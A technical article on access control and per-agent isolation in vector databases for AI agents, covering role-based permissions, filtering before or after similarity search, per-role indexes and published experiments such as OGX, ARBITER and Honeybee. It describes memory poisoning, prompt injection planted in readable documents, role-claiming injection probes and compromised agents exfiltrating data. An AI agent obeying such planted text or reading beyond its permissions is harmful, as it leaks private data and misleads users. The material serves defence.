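# Access control and per-agent isolation for vector databases: limiting memory poisoning and data exfiltration

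## How agents use vector databases and why similarity search ignores permissions

A vector database, or vector store, holds pieces of text with lists of numbers that represent their content, and it returns the pieces closest to a query. AI agents, which are language models that work through a task in several steps and can call other software, use vector databases to look things up in company documents and to keep notes from earlier work. The search does not depend on who is asking, so a company that keeps all its text in one store has to add its own access control, meaning rules and mechanisms that determine who may read or write which entries.

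An imaginary company's store holds 10,000 pieces of text. Its support agent, which answers customers, may read 500 of them. Its payroll agent, which answers staff, may read 2,000. The two sets overlap in 200 pieces, such as the holiday calendar and the office addresses. Neither agent may read the remaining 7,700 pieces, such as contracts and board papers. The company can't control what customers write to the support agent.

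### From a document to the model's input

Suppose a payroll document sets out salary bands. A program first splits it into chunks, short passages that the database stores as separate entries. An embedding model then turns each chunk into an embedding, a fixed-length list of numbers. *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (2026) explains that the model places texts with similar meanings close together and dissimilar ones far apart. Distance can therefore serve as an imperfect measure of difference in meaning. For example, a model that learned to match paraphrases will not necessarily place a question near its correct answer, because the two use different words.

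Now an employee asks the payroll agent what a senior support worker earns. The system embeds the question too, and the database scores stored chunks against it. The usual score is cosine similarity, which *Query-Adaptive Semantic Chunking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives in its standard form:

sim(d, q) = e(d) · e(q) / (‖e(d)‖ ‖e(q)‖)

Here e(d) is the embedding of the stored text and e(q) is the embedding of the query. The score ranges from −1 to 1 and depends only on the angle between the two embeddings. The database returns the k chunks with the highest scores. The agent's software then adds their text to the model's input along with the query, and the model uses both to answer.

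*Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) gave this technique its name, retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Lewis and colleagues split a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia into 21 million 100-word chunks and put every embedding in a single index. During training, their system fetched five or ten chunks per question and added them to the model's input. Wikipedia is public, so the design didn't need a permission step, and a company that copies the design for its own files won't get one either.

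### How the index finds neighbours

Comparing the query with every entry gives an exact answer and is practical for 10,000 chunks, but the work grows in proportion to the size of the store. At 21 million chunks, it is too slow to repeat for every question. Lewis and colleagues therefore used an approximate index called HNSW (hierarchical navigable small world), which Malkov and Yashunin introduced in *Efficient and robust approximate nearest neighbor search using Hierarchical Navigable Small World graphs* (2016).

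HNSW links each entry to a limited number of nearby entries. All entries are in the bottom layer of the graph, and some, chosen at random, are also in higher layers. Each higher layer has far fewer entries, with longer links between them. A search starts in the top layer and repeatedly moves to the linked entry closest to the query. When no linked entry is closer than the current one, the search continues from that entry in the layer below. In the bottom layer, it keeps a list of up to ef of the closest entries found so far and repeatedly explores the neighbours of the closest unexplored candidate. It stops when that candidate is further from the query than the furthest entry on the list. The number of steps grows roughly with the logarithm of the store's size.

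This shortcut can make the search miss a true neighbour. Recall@k is the fraction of the true k nearest entries that the search finds. Once permissions apply, only entries the requester may read count as true neighbours. A longer candidate list raises recall but slows the query. *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing* (Han, Chakraborty and Mehrotra, 2026) gives the usual length as five to ten times k.

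The links depend only on distances, not on permissions. A search on behalf of the support agent therefore passes through salary tables and board papers, and those entries take up places on the candidate list.

### Memories an agent writes for itself

Documents come from people, while an agent's memory consists of entries that the agent itself writes to a persistent store and retrieves in later sessions. Say a customer tells the support agent that they want every refund as store credit. At the end of the conversation, the agent writes a one-sentence note, which its software embeds and stores like any other chunk. When the customer writes again a month later, the new message's embedding is close to the note's, so the software adds the note to the model's input.

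*Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) describes agent memory as a loop of writing, managing and reading. In some systems, the model decides when to write and does so by calling a function. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the 2023 system MemGPT as an example. The planner in *M-Plan* (2026) starts with an empty store, fills it while the agent works, and retrieves items by cosine similarity. It then follows links between similar tasks, retrieving more items because they resemble other results.

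Such a store can contain unreliable memories even when nobody means harm. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao et al., 2026) lists the sources of a memory as explicit user instructions, conversation summaries, the agent's observations, and memories from other agents. The survey points out that a summariser authorised to write to memory can turn a user's tentative claim into an apparent fact. The refund note raises a further problem because it concerns one customer, but the support agent serves all of them. Giving the support agent permission to read the note is too coarse a control to keep it out of another customer's conversation.

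### Roles and readable sets

Permissions attach to principals, which are any identities the system can recognise, such as a person, an agent or a background service. The simplest record of permissions is an access control list, which shows who may use each object and what each principal may do with it. These lists become hard to maintain when a large workforce keeps changing jobs. Role-based access control (RBAC) assigns permissions through roles instead. David Ferraiolo and Rick Kuhn formalised it in 1992, and it became an American national standard in 2004, according to the *Role Based Access Control* page of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). *Proposed NIST Standard for Role-Based Access Control* (Ferraiolo, Sandhu and colleagues, 2001) sets out the core model, in which administrators grant permissions to roles and users get them by holding those roles. A user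 can hold many roles and exercise the permissions of several at once.

Zhong, Lentz and colleagues (2026), in *Honeybee*, apply the model to vector databases. Their definition needs a set of users, a set of roles, a set of documents and two mappings. Write roles(u) for the roles that user u holds, and docs(r) for the documents that role r may read. The user's readable set is the union

readable(u) = ⋃ docs(r), over every role r in roles(u)

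An agent counts as a user here. In the imaginary company, the support agent's role covers 500 chunks, or an authorised share of 5% of the store. The payroll agent's share is 20%. A single agent with both roles could read 500 + 2,000 − 200 = 2,300 chunks, or 23%. Because the formula is a union, giving an agent an extra role for convenience can expand its access but never reduce it.

This definition assigns permissions to documents, but one document may yield many embeddings, so each chunk must be stored with its document's permissions. The formula also covers only reading. Writing needs separate grants, since an agent that may read an entry does not necessarily have the right to change it.

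Attribute-based access control (ABAC) is more flexible than RBAC. *Guide to Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Definition and Considerations* (Ferraiolo, Kuhn and colleagues, 2014) defines an ABAC system as one that evaluates attributes of the requester, the object, the operation and sometimes the surrounding conditions against a policy. A rule might permit access when the chunk's department matches the agent's and the request comes during office hours. NIST's page calls ABAC potentially easy to set up but complex to manage.

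Row-level security is a feature of databases such as PostgreSQL and SQL Server that applies a permission rule to each row a query touches. It enforces an access policy, which can use roles or attributes. With an RBAC policy, the database looks up the requester's roles in one table and the roles' permissions in another, then keeps the rows that match.

### Why a similarity score cannot decide who may read

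A safe search has to satisfy two conditions at once. Arceo and Narsing (2026), in *Securing the Agent*, write the set of entries it may return as

{ d in D : relevance(q, d) > θ and P(u, d) = permit }

where q is the query, u the requester, θ a threshold of relevance and P the permission policy. Where a search returns a fixed number of results, the same condition asks for the k entries nearest to the query within readable(u). Both kinds of error cost something. Han and colleagues give the example of a clinical query that misses a record the physician was entitled to see, which can change a treatment decision. In the other direction, Arceo and Narsing assume that the model may leak anything in its input, so they want the permission check to finish before any text gets there.

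Similarity search can't enforce permissions because cosine similarity depends only on the stored text and the query, not on who is asking. If the support agent and the payroll agent send the same question about salaries, a salary chunk gets the same score for both, even though only the payroll agent may read it. Any score threshold therefore returns the chunk to both agents or to neither. The same is true of all 1,800 chunks in the company's store that only the payroll agent may read and all 300 that only the support agent may read.

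A better embedding model would not enforce permissions, because it would rank the salary table higher for a question about salaries regardless of who asked. Writing "I am the payroll agent" into the query doesn't help either, since anyone can type that. Some memory systems weight similarity by how recent and important an entry is, as *From Storage to Experience* (2026) describes, and others match keywords, but none of these signals reflects the requester's permissions. Two payslips made from the same template can have almost identical text, and therefore almost identical embeddings, even though each is meant for a different employee.

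If permission were unrelated to topic, an average of 0.5 of the ten chunks nearest to a query would be ones the support agent may read. The number will usually be higher for real questions, because customers mostly ask about things in the support documents. Even so, experiments without a permission check show frequent leaks. *Isolation Is Not Confidentiality* (Nouyep, Puys and Salva, 2026) reports an unauthorised document for every query, and Arceo and Narsing found leaks in 98 to 100% of their probes.

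Several recent systems are an apparent exception because they build permissions into the vectors. Nouyep and colleagues analyse how they do this. In one variant, a trusted server appends an extra block of numbers, called an anchor, to every embedding. All documents under one policy share the same anchor, which is at right angles to the anchors of other policies. The server also appends the matching anchor to the query. With embeddings of length 1 and an anchor of length M, a document under the same policy scores (s + M²) / (1 + M²), where s is the original similarity, which is at least −1. A document under another policy scores at most 1 / (1 + M²). If M² is greater than 2, every document under the right policy outranks every document under a wrong one.

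The ranking now respects permissions only because the server checked who was asking before it chose the anchor, and because the transformation is secret. The similarity search only applies the resulting access decision.

### Two harms and four attacker positions

Permissions on a vector store limit two harms. Memory poisoning means adding an entry that later misleads or instructs the agent that retrieves it, a failure of integrity because the agent can no longer rely on what it reads. Exfiltration means moving data to someone who is not entitled to it, a failure of confidentiality. Write permissions mainly limit poisoning and read permissions mainly limit exfiltration, though an attack can combine the two. If the support agent is allowed to write to the 200 shared entries, the payroll agent can retrieve a customer's message, and an attacker could use an instruction planted there to request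 salary data.

How much a given control achieves depends on where the attacker stands. Four positions cover most of the published attacks.

- A legitimate user has an account or a chat window and asks questions through it. A customer of the imaginary company can try to draw out more than the support agent should tell them. They can also try to plant a memory, since some poisoning attacks need nothing beyond ordinary queries.
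- An author of outside content never has to talk to the agent. They write a web page, an e-mail or a file and wait for the agent to read it. The usual tool is prompt injection, text written so that a model will take it as an instruction. Lin and colleagues cite an attack that works through a web page the agent visits in the course of normal work.
- A compromised agent already holds valid credentials. Its instructions may have come from a planted text or from an intruder who controls its software, but its requests look like any others and pass the permission check. With the payroll agent, that puts 2,000 chunks within reach.
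- Someone with access to the database itself, such as a cloud provider's employee or a thief with a backup, can copy embeddings and any text stored with them without sending a query. Nouyep and colleagues study a provider of this kind, one that runs the database faithfully and looks at what it holds. Arceo and Narsing leave insiders with infrastructure access out of their threat model, reasonably enough, because a check that runs when a query arrives has no hold on a person who never sends one.

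## Checking read permissions before, during or after the search

A permission check can run before, during or after the search. The policy is the same in each case, but the timing of the check affects how many useful results an agent gets and how much data is exposed if the check is missing. Whenever the check runs, the permission data must be available when the query arrives. Nouyep and colleagues point out that this applies to filters on stored labels, separate indexes and gateways in front of the database.

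### Filtering the results after the search

Post-filtering means searching the whole store and then discarding the results the requester may not read. In the imaginary company, the support agent needs five chunks to answer a question. Its software requests the 25 nearest chunks from the database, which searches all 10,000 without checking permissions. The software then looks up the permissions of those 25, drops the ones the support agent may not read and puts up to five of the rest in the model's input.

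OpenFGA's *RAG Authorization*, a guide to using an open-source permission system with RAG, calls this the most common approach. It works with any vector database, because the database needs no permission feature. The guide says the software can either check each candidate in turn or fetch a list of everything the user may read and keep only the candidates on that list.

When the software between the database and the model checks permissions after the search, it passes on only the chunks the agent may read. Forbidden text still leaves the database and stays briefly in that software's memory, where a log or cache could keep a copy. If a programmer forgets the check, the model gets everything the search found. If the chunks the support agent may read are spread evenly through the store, about 24 of the 25 candidates will be forbidden.

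### How many candidates post-filtering needs

When the search is exact, the chunks that pass are always the nearest readable ones, because any closer readable chunk would also have been among the candidates. Post-filtering can therefore fail only by running short. With n candidates and an authorised share s, the average number that pass is

n × s

if readable chunks are spread evenly. The support agent's share is 5%, so 25 candidates yield 25 × 0.05 = 1.25 readable chunks on average, and Recall@5 is about 0.25. In 28% of searches, no candidate passes. Fewer than one search in a hundred yields all five.

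For an agent that may read 5% of the store, a search must retrieve 5 / 0.05 = 100 candidates to find five readable chunks on average. With 100 candidates, 44% of searches still find fewer than five, and finding five 95% of the time takes about 180. The payroll agent, which may read 20% of the store, needs only 25 candidates to average five.

OpenFGA advises fetching two to three times as many candidates as the agent needs. The support agent would then fetch 10 to 15, and even with 15, none would pass the permission check in 46% of searches. The advice suits an agent that is allowed to read a third to a half of the store, or more.

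In real stores, the chunks an agent may read are not spread evenly, because embeddings group chunks by topic and permissions often follow topic too. For a typical customer question, 25 candidates may be plenty. But suppose a customer asks which day of the month the company pays its staff, and the answer is on a page that both agents may read. If 300 payslips are closer to the question than that page, the page is the 301st candidate. A search for 100 candidates then returns only payslips, none of which the support agent may read, whereas an even spread would give it five readable chunks on average.

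The software could keep fetching larger batches until five chunks pass the permission check. If most of the closest matches are off limits, this could mean going through much of the store, and the delay itself can reveal something about the hidden entries. If the software stops early instead, the model isn't told that the filter removed anything, so it may answer confidently from the one chunk left.

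### Filtering inside the search

Pre-filtering avoids the shortage by making the permission rule part of the query. The software sends the question's embedding and a condition, such as "the support role may read this chunk", and the database counts only matching chunks as results. Engineers also call this predicate pushdown. The condition relies on the permission label stored with each chunk. Arceo and Narsing's system attaches this label when it takes in the document.

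When the readable set is small, the database can select those chunks first and compare the question with every one. For the support agent, this gives perfect recall with 500 comparisons instead of 10,000. But searching the same 5% of a store of 21 million chunks would take more than a million comparisons, so a large store needs an approximate index.

An HNSW index complicates filtering because it links entries without regard to permissions. Suppose each entry links to 32 others and an agent can read 5% of all entries. On average, only 1.6 of those 32 neighbours are readable, so a search that skips unreadable entries may run out of links before it reaches the area nearest the query. A search that passes through unreadable entries but leaves them out of the results does reach that area, but it scores about 20 entries for every one it is allowed to return. Different index layouts can reduce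 this extra scoring.

Arceo and Narsing recommend databases that can filter during the search, including pgvector, Qdrant and Milvus. They write that this filtering maintains perfect recall whatever the size of the store. That is true of an exact search, but an approximate search can still miss a readable neighbour.

*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) also advises checking permissions before the vector search where possible, so that a forbidden document's embedding has no influence on the user's results. A search that compares the question only with chunks the user may read meets this standard. If the search passes through unreadable entries in an HNSW graph, it does not quite meet the standard, because those entries still affect the search's route and duration, even though the model never sees their text.

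If the application leaves out the condition, the database returns the five nearest chunks, whoever owns them. Row-level security removes this risk by having the database add the condition itself. *Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 118 papers on protecting RAG systems, cites an experiment by Budigi and Sirigiri in which row-level security cut leakage between tenants (customers, departments or teams whose data the system must keep apart) from 0.2% to zero over 1,000 queries.

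The filter also depends on correct labels. Liu and colleagues tested this with 192 documents and four language models by removing or changing 12.5% of the permission labels. When the system treated a missing label as permission, it let through 12.5% of the forbidden documents that the test queries targeted. The models then copied passages of at least 20 tokens (words or parts of words) in 9.4 to 12.5% of the forbidden cases. Treating a missing label as a refusal stopped every leak but made ordinary answers slightly worse. Their word overlap with the reference answers fell from 0.250–0.369 to 0.226–0.349 across the four models.

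Refusing by default did not help with wrong labels, because a wrong label looks like a valid one. The filter again let through 12.5% of the forbidden documents.

### Checking the whole store before any search

The software can also check permission for a whole store before searching it. It compares the agent's role with the store's access rule and, if the rule doesn't allow that role, rejects the request before the database reads any embeddings. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes the usual role-based control in RAG systems as stopping unauthorised users before they can send a retrieval request.

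Such a check is fast, but it can only let an agent into a whole store or keep it out. If the imaginary company keeps everything in one store, admitting the support agent exposes 9,500 chunks it isn't allowed to read, and refusing it withholds the 500 it needs. The company would first have to divide its text into stores that match its roles. If the check is then missing, an agent can search another team's store by naming it, though any filters on individual chunks still apply.

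A permitted store can also contain harmful text. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* describes an attacker who plants instructions in a document that requires little clearance. Anyone may read the document, so it passes the permission check, and the model may follow the instructions. The review favours checking permissions again and filtering in finer detail just before the text enters the model's input. This would catch a forbidden passage that an earlier check missed, but a permission check alone would still let the planted instructions through.

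### What the OGX experiments measured

Arceo and Narsing combined these checks in OGX, an open-source server for AI agents that used to be called Llama Stack. The server first checks whether the user may open a store. It filters during the search if the database supports it, and always filters the results afterwards. By default, it refuses any access that no rule explicitly permits.

Their main experiment had three invented tenants (finance, engineering and legal), each with 100 documents of about 512 tokens, with some overlap in topic. Searches ran with or without the permission gate, and the loop that calls the model and its tools ran on either the user's side (the client) or the server, giving four configurations.

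Each configuration received 300 legitimate queries and 300 cross-tenant probes, such as a finance user asking for engineering documents. A probe counted as a leak if the search returned any unauthorised chunk. Without the gate, 98 to 100% of the probes leaked, and with the gate none did. Another 90 probes per configuration used prompt injection, such as claiming a different role or asking for a debugging mode.

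| Loop runs on | Permission gate | Injection probes that leaked | Mean response time | Queries per second, 25 at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client | No | 72 of 90 | 4.2 s | 5.4 |
| Client | Yes | 0 of 90 | 3.9 s | 4.2 |
| Server | No | 56 of 90 | 7.6 s | 2.2 |
| Server | Yes | 0 of 90 | 6.9 s | 2.6 |

The injections failed because the gate compares the user's verified attributes with the document's label and does not use the wording of the question. A finance user who claims to be an engineer still has a finance user's access. Without the gate, the leaks came from ordinary similarity search, not from clever wording.

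Zero leaks in 300 probes makes a random failure rate above about 1% unlikely. The experiment gives much less information about failures in the permission data, because Arceo and Narsing labelled the documents themselves and a mock login service supplied each user's tenant.

The gate added about 19 milliseconds to a search: about 14 for the login server, about 5 for finding the tenant's store and less than 1 for evaluating the rule. The model took about 450 milliseconds when self-hosted and 3 to 7 seconds through a commercial service, so the gate's delay is small in either case. Arceo and Narsing also conclude that gating does not reduce throughput, but the results in the table are mixed. At 25 simultaneous requests, throughput fell by about a fifth with the loop on the client and rose slightly with the loop on the server.

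Filtering can also improve relevance. In a separate benchmark with synthetic embeddings, where chunks from different tenants had a similarity of about 0.95, 52% of unfiltered queries leaked other tenants' chunks. Filtering raised the fraction of relevant chunks in the top five results from 0.200 to 0.433, because other tenants' near-duplicates no longer took up places.

The worst result came from post-filtering in larger stores. The database in this test, sqlite-vec, could not filter during the search, so the software fetched 25 candidates for every five results it needed. Recall@5 was 1.000 in a store of 100 chunks, 0.100 at 1,000, 0.010 at 10,000 and 0.002 at 50,000. No forbidden chunk got through at any size, but at 50,000 chunks the agent missed nearly everything it should have found.

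These numbers do not apply to every store of 50,000 chunks. Recall fell by the same factor as the store grew, but it would have stayed the same if the tenant could read a constant share of the chunks and those chunks were spread evenly. A tenant that may read 5% would average 1.25 readable candidates out of 25 in a store of either size. The decline would make sense if the tenant's own documents stayed few while other tenants' documents increased, but Arceo and Narsing do not give the tenant's share. They put recall at 1.000 for databases that filter during the search, though their table of measurements covers only sqlite-vec.

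### Why the server should run the check

The gate stopped every probe whether the loop ran on the client or on the server, but its guarantee is weaker on the client. There, the client's software has to call the gated version of the search. An attacker who controls that software can call the ungated version instead, and leakage returns to 100%. Arceo and Narsing's probes did not test this attack, because they changed what the user asked while the client always made the correct call.

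When the loop runs on the server, the client can send any question but cannot choose how the server searches. The server identifies the tenant from the user's login and adds the filter itself. This only helps if the client cannot run searches that skip the permission check, so a company that moves the loop to its server also has to block the client's old way of searching.

The server cannot control tools that run on the client. If the support agent calls a program on an employee's laptop, OGX can label that program as client-side but cannot enforce rules inside it.

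Running the loop on the server added about three seconds per request in these tests, and the client-side loop handled roughly twice as many queries under heavy load. Arceo and Narsing therefore consider the client-side loop practical when every tenant is trusted. The imaginary company's support agent does not meet that condition, because customers write its input.

Their guarantee of zero leakage rests on four assumptions:

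- The login service matches each user to the right tenant.
- Nobody can change a document's ownership label after the system has taken it in.
- The model may leak anything in its input.
- A database that offers filtering during the search applies the filters correctly.

The guarantee does not cover a compromised server, timing leaks, or facts the model learned in training. It also holds only if the server checks the right person's permissions. Agents often call tools with their own credentials instead of the user's, so a correctly checked search can still return data the user should not see.

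The assumptions about logins and labels deserve the most attention because they concern data that people maintain. In Liu and colleagues' test, wrong labels let forbidden documents through even though the filter worked correctly.

### What the figure of 86.1% counts

A result from *Authorization-First Retrieval* (Namboothiri, 2026) may overstate how often post-filtering fails. Liu and colleagues write that fetching first and checking afterwards "exposes unauthorized context" in 86.1% of base queries, but their table of results gives that figure as the rate at which the search retrieved unauthorised chunks. The table lists leaks in the answers separately, at 41.3% and 29.5%, which Namboothiri detected by matching keywords. All three figures fell to zero under authorisation-first retrieval.

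The 86.1% therefore measures what the search fetched, not how often forbidden text reached a user. A high figure is normal for post-filtering, even when the filter works perfectly. For the support agent, assuming an even spread, almost every set of 25 candidates would include an unauthorised chunk before the filter ran.

The answer leaks are harder to interpret because a working post-filter should keep forbidden chunks out of the model's input. They suggest either that some text got past the check or that the keywords matched something the model had learned in training. The survey does not establish which happened or identify the conditions behind the two percentages.

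Under Namboothiri's definition of authorisation-first retrieval, the permission check must determine which entries the search may consider at all. It therefore makes sense to count retrieval alone, since fetching a forbidden chunk breaks the rule even if the software deletes it a moment later. The rule is useful because it removes a later step that someone could forget. However, the 86.1% is not the chance that post-filtering leaks a secret.

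### Using a language model as the filter

All the checks so far apply a fixed rule to a label. In *ARBITER*, Lorenzo, Drago and colleagues (2025) tried having a language model decide whether to allow access instead. They argue that fixed labels take a lot of work to keep up to date and are never perfect, whereas an administrator can change a model's instructions in plain language.

ARBITER gives the model a short description of each role and worked examples. The model identifies which roles' users could reasonably ask the question and blocks the request if the user's role is not among them. The system then adds the role to the search query, which makes suitable documents more likely to come up but does not exclude others. After the model writes an answer, a separate program checks it against the retrieved text, and the model judges whether the user's role allows them to see the answer.

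The test used 603 spells from the game *Dungeons & Dragons*, each labelled with the character classes that can cast it. Of 389 queries, the system should have blocked 261 and allowed 128. For comparison, a static filter compared the user's class with each spell's labels and passed the permitted spells to the same model. Lorenzo and colleagues scored both methods by F1, which combines precision (the fraction of blocked queries that should have been blocked) and recall (the fraction of forbidden queries that the method blocked).

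The best of four models reached an F1 of 0.89, and the others scored 0.83 to 0.87. The static filter scored 0.93 to 0.94. With no filter, F1 was 0.32 to 0.43.

The two methods differ mostly in how many forbidden queries they let through, which is the dangerous kind of error. With the best model, ARBITER blocked 91% of the 261 forbidden queries and the static filter blocked 98%, so about 23 got through ARBITER and about five got through the static filter. Both methods also refused more than 30 of the 128 legitimate queries.

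Some of the static filter's errors weren't caused by its permission rule. The search dropped documents with a similarity below 0.5, so it returned nothing for some permitted questions. In other cases, the filter withheld the right document but the model answered from its own knowledge of the game. ARBITER can catch this kind of leak because it checks the finished answer, which a document filter does not. A model is unlikely to have learned a company's payroll table in training, so the static filter would probably do better on private data.

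Lorenzo and colleagues acknowledge that the gap may be too large for settings such as classified documents. They did not measure the delay from the extra model calls, use real company data, or include a dedicated set of prompt injections in their test. Such attacks matter more for ARBITER than for a fixed rule because ARBITER's filter has to read the attacker's text.

*Authorization Before Retrieval* (2026) argues that access decisions should follow deterministic rules outside the language model, and that models can help people write and review those rules. The ARBITER results support this division of work. In the imaginary company, a fixed rule should determine which chunks the support agent may read, and a model could then check the answers for sensitive material. If that model makes a mistake, the agent still can't read the 9,500 chunks outside its role.

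## One shared index or many separate ones

The support agent is allowed to read only one chunk in twenty, so most of the chunks examined in a search of the shared store are ones the agent will never receive. The company could instead build a separate index for each role and fill it only with chunks that role is allowed to read. Each search would then examine fewer chunks, but the company would have to store a copy of each chunk for every role allowed to read it.

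### How quickly the copies add up

The support agent's separate index holds 500 chunks, and the payroll agent's holds 2,000. Because 200 chunks are in both, the two indexes store 2,500 embeddings for 2,300 distinct chunks, which is 9% more than a shared index would store. For the whole company, the increase is only 2%, because the other 7,700 chunks can go in an index of their own. Other layouts fall between one shared index and a separate index for each agent.

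| Layout | Embeddings stored | Support agent searches | Payroll agent searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| One index for everything | 10,000 | 10,000 (5% readable) | 10,000 (20% readable) |
| One index for both agents, one for the rest | 10,000 | 2,300 (22% readable) | 2,300 (87% readable) |
| One index per role, one for the rest | 10,200 | 500 (all readable) | 2,000 (all readable) |
| One index per exact set of readers | 10,000 | 300 + 200 (all readable) | 1,800 + 200 (all readable) |

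The last layout duplicates nothing, and its searches never touch a forbidden chunk. It works here because two agents produce only three sets of readers: support alone, payroll alone and both. More roles produce many more sets, and each query has to search every set that includes its role. The test policies that Han and colleagues generated had 64 to 87 roles and 641 to 757 distinct sets of readers.

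One index per role stores each chunk once for every role that may read it. Compared with a single shared index, the memory needed is therefore

Σ |docs(r)| / |D|, summed over all roles r

where D is the set of all chunks. This is simply the average number of roles that may read a chunk.

When each role has its own index, the ratio of stored embeddings to distinct chunks depends on how much the roles share. Suppose every role has 300 chunks of its own and shares 200 with all the others. Ten such roles need 5,000 stored embeddings for 3,200 distinct chunks, a ratio of 1.56, and adding more roles never raises the ratio above 1.67. If each role instead has 100 chunks of its own and shares 400, the ratio is 3.6 for ten roles and 4.8 for a hundred. If a hundred roles all use exactly the same chunks, each chunk is stored a hundred times.

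### Why a mixed index is slower

Han and colleagues call an index pure for a role if it holds only entries that role may read, and impure otherwise. They measure impurity with an inflation factor:

λ = |entries in the index| / |entries in the index that the role may read|, rounded up

In the shared index, λ is 20 for the support agent and 5 for the payroll agent. In the index that serves just the two of them, it falls to 5 and 2. To keep its recall in an impure index, a search has to lengthen its candidate list, whose normal length is ef, by the factor λ. Han and colleagues estimate the time this takes as

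cost = a · log |index| + b · λ · ef + c

They fitted the constants by timing searches on one machine. For vectors of 128 numbers, a is 0.082 (with a base-2 logarithm), b is 0.116 and c is 2.31. If the support agent wants five chunks and needs a candidate list of 50 in a pure index, searching its own 500 chunks takes about 8.8 on this scale. In the shared index, the list grows to 1,000 entries and the search time to about 119, or 13.5 times as much. Almost all of the difference comes from the longer list, since the larger index raises the logarithm term only from 0.7 to 1.1. A role's own index is fast because it is pure, so two roles with nearly the same permissions lose little speed by sharing one.

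The imaginary company is too small for any of this to matter. In Han and colleagues' tests, comparing the query with every vector beat an HNSW graph in groups of fewer than about 2,600 to 3,000 vectors. Both agents' separate indexes are smaller than that, so the database could store them as plain lists and search them exactly. The trade-off between memory and speed becomes serious in stores of a million entries or more.

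A shared index can also suit an individual tenant's data poorly. *Curator* (2024) illustrates this with an index that sorts vectors into clusters and scans the three closest to the query. If a tenant has few entries, three clusters sized for all tenants' data may contain fewer of them than the k results requested. If a tenant has many entries, an index built for that tenant alone would use smaller clusters in that region and compute fewer distances.

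### Keeping one copy and improving the filter

Before making copies, a company can try an index designed for filtering. In an ordinary HNSW graph, few of an entry's links lead to entries the agent can read. Adding links is the obvious remedy, and in *Curator*, Jin, Maggs and colleagues (2026) estimate how many it would take. If a search needs m readable neighbours at each entry and the agent can read a share s of all entries, each entry needs about m / s links. For the support agent, which can read 5% of entries, 16 readable neighbours would take 320 links per entry.

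*ACORN* (2024) presents two versions of such an index. ACORN-γ makes every entry's list of neighbours γ times as long during construction. ACORN-1 builds something close to a normal graph and compensates by also searching neighbours of neighbours at query time. At a recall of 0.9, ACORN-γ handled 2 to 1,000 times as many queries per second as earlier methods, with the largest gain on a set of 25 million vectors. ACORN-1 was up to five times slower than ACORN-γ to search but 9 to 53 times faster to build.

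This approach is harder to use for roles that can read only a few entries. In one of Han and colleagues' test sets, the smallest role could read so few that γ would have had to be 23,810. They set it to 12 instead and had the software scan a role's entries directly when the role could read less than a twelfth of the total. On the same data, ACORN-γ reached a recall of 0.94 to 0.97, while ACORN-1 stayed below 0.40, which would make its speed of little use to an agent.

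Jin and colleagues keep the graph unchanged and add a second index for narrow filters, a tree that repeatedly divides the vectors into clusters and stores each vector once. Every label, such as a role, has its own index inside that tree, made of short lists of entry numbers. A common label's lists sit deep in the tree, in small clusters, while a rare label's lists sit higher up so that the search doesn't have to open many nearly empty clusters. A Bloom filter, a compact record at each branch, helps the search judge whether the label's index continues below. It sometimes gives a false positive, which wastes a step, but results come only from the label's own lists.

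The tests used filters that matched 0.1% to 20% of the entries, a range that includes the filters for both of the company's agents. Adding the tree to an ACORN index made queries up to 20.9 times faster than ACORN's usual fallback of scanning all the matching entries, and used only 4.3% more memory. Jin and colleagues name user permissions as one use for such filters, but their main comparison used synthetic labels rather than a company's roles.

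### How Honeybee divides a store by role

Honeybee, the system that Zhong and colleagues presented at the SIGMOD database conference in 2026, sits between a single index and one per role. It divides the store into partitions that may overlap, each with its own index. An administrator sets a memory limit α and a recall target ε, and Honeybee looks for the set of partitions Π that solves this problem:

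minimise the average over users u of latency(Π, u)

subject to Σ |π| / |D| ≤ α, summed over all partitions π in Π, and average recall ≥ ε

A memory limit of 1.4 allows 40% more stored vectors than a single index. Latency is estimated with a model much like Han and colleagues' cost formula. For each partition a user has to search, the model multiplies the logarithm of the partition's size by a linear function of ef, the length of the candidate list. A second model predicts recall, which at first grows in proportion to ef · s / k, where s is the share of the partition that the user may read, and then levels off. Dividing the store raises s, so a shorter candidate list achieves the same recall.

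An exact solution would have to consider every way of assigning every document, which is impractical for a large store. Honeybee therefore assigns whole roles. Zhong and colleagues call roles the "thin waist" of a permission system, because a company may have tens of thousands of users but only tens or hundreds of roles. Roles also change less often than the people who hold them. Dividing the store more finely adds little benefit. In their tests, moving from an index per role to one per combination of roles could take more than 50 times the memory and cut latency by less than half.

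The partitioning algorithm is greedy, meaning that it takes the best available step each time and doesn't reconsider.

1. It starts with one partition that holds every document and serves every role.
2. It picks the largest partition that serves more than one role.
3. For each of those roles, it estimates how much time a move to a new partition would save and how much memory the move would add.
4. It moves the role with the best saving per unit of memory. The new partition gets all of that role's documents, and the old one drops those that none of its remaining roles may read.
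5. It keeps moving roles until searches stop getting faster, the memory runs out or a different partition has become the largest. Then it returns to step 2.

In the imaginary company, suppose a legal role reads the other 7,700 chunks. Moving the support role to its own partition creates a partition of 500 chunks but removes only 300 from the original, because the payroll role still needs the 200 shared chunks. The total rises to 10,200. Moving the payroll role into a third partition then doesn't increase the total, because the legal role doesn't need any of the payroll role's chunks.

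Each role's documents stay together in one partition. Splitting them would mean searching several indexes, and the costs of those searches add up.

For each query, Honeybee looks up the user's combination of roles in a routing table, which lists a small set of partitions that together contain everything the user may read. A table with ten thousand entries takes up a few hundred kilobytes. Honeybee searches the listed partitions, removes forbidden documents from each partition's results, merges what remains and returns the nearest k. The filtering is necessary because most partitions serve several roles. The partitions are meant to speed up search rather than enforce the policy, although a smaller partition limits what a query could expose if the filter were omitted.

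The recall model can overestimate recall for users with several roles. Zhong and colleagues describe a user who can read 90% of a partition of 2,000 documents and 0.5% of another with 100,000. They average the two shares to about 45% and conclude that a short candidate list is enough. But the larger partition holds 500 of the user's 2,300 readable documents. If relevant documents are spread evenly among those 2,300, about two of the ten nearest are in the larger partition, and a short list would usually miss them.

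### What Honeybee gained on four kinds of permissions

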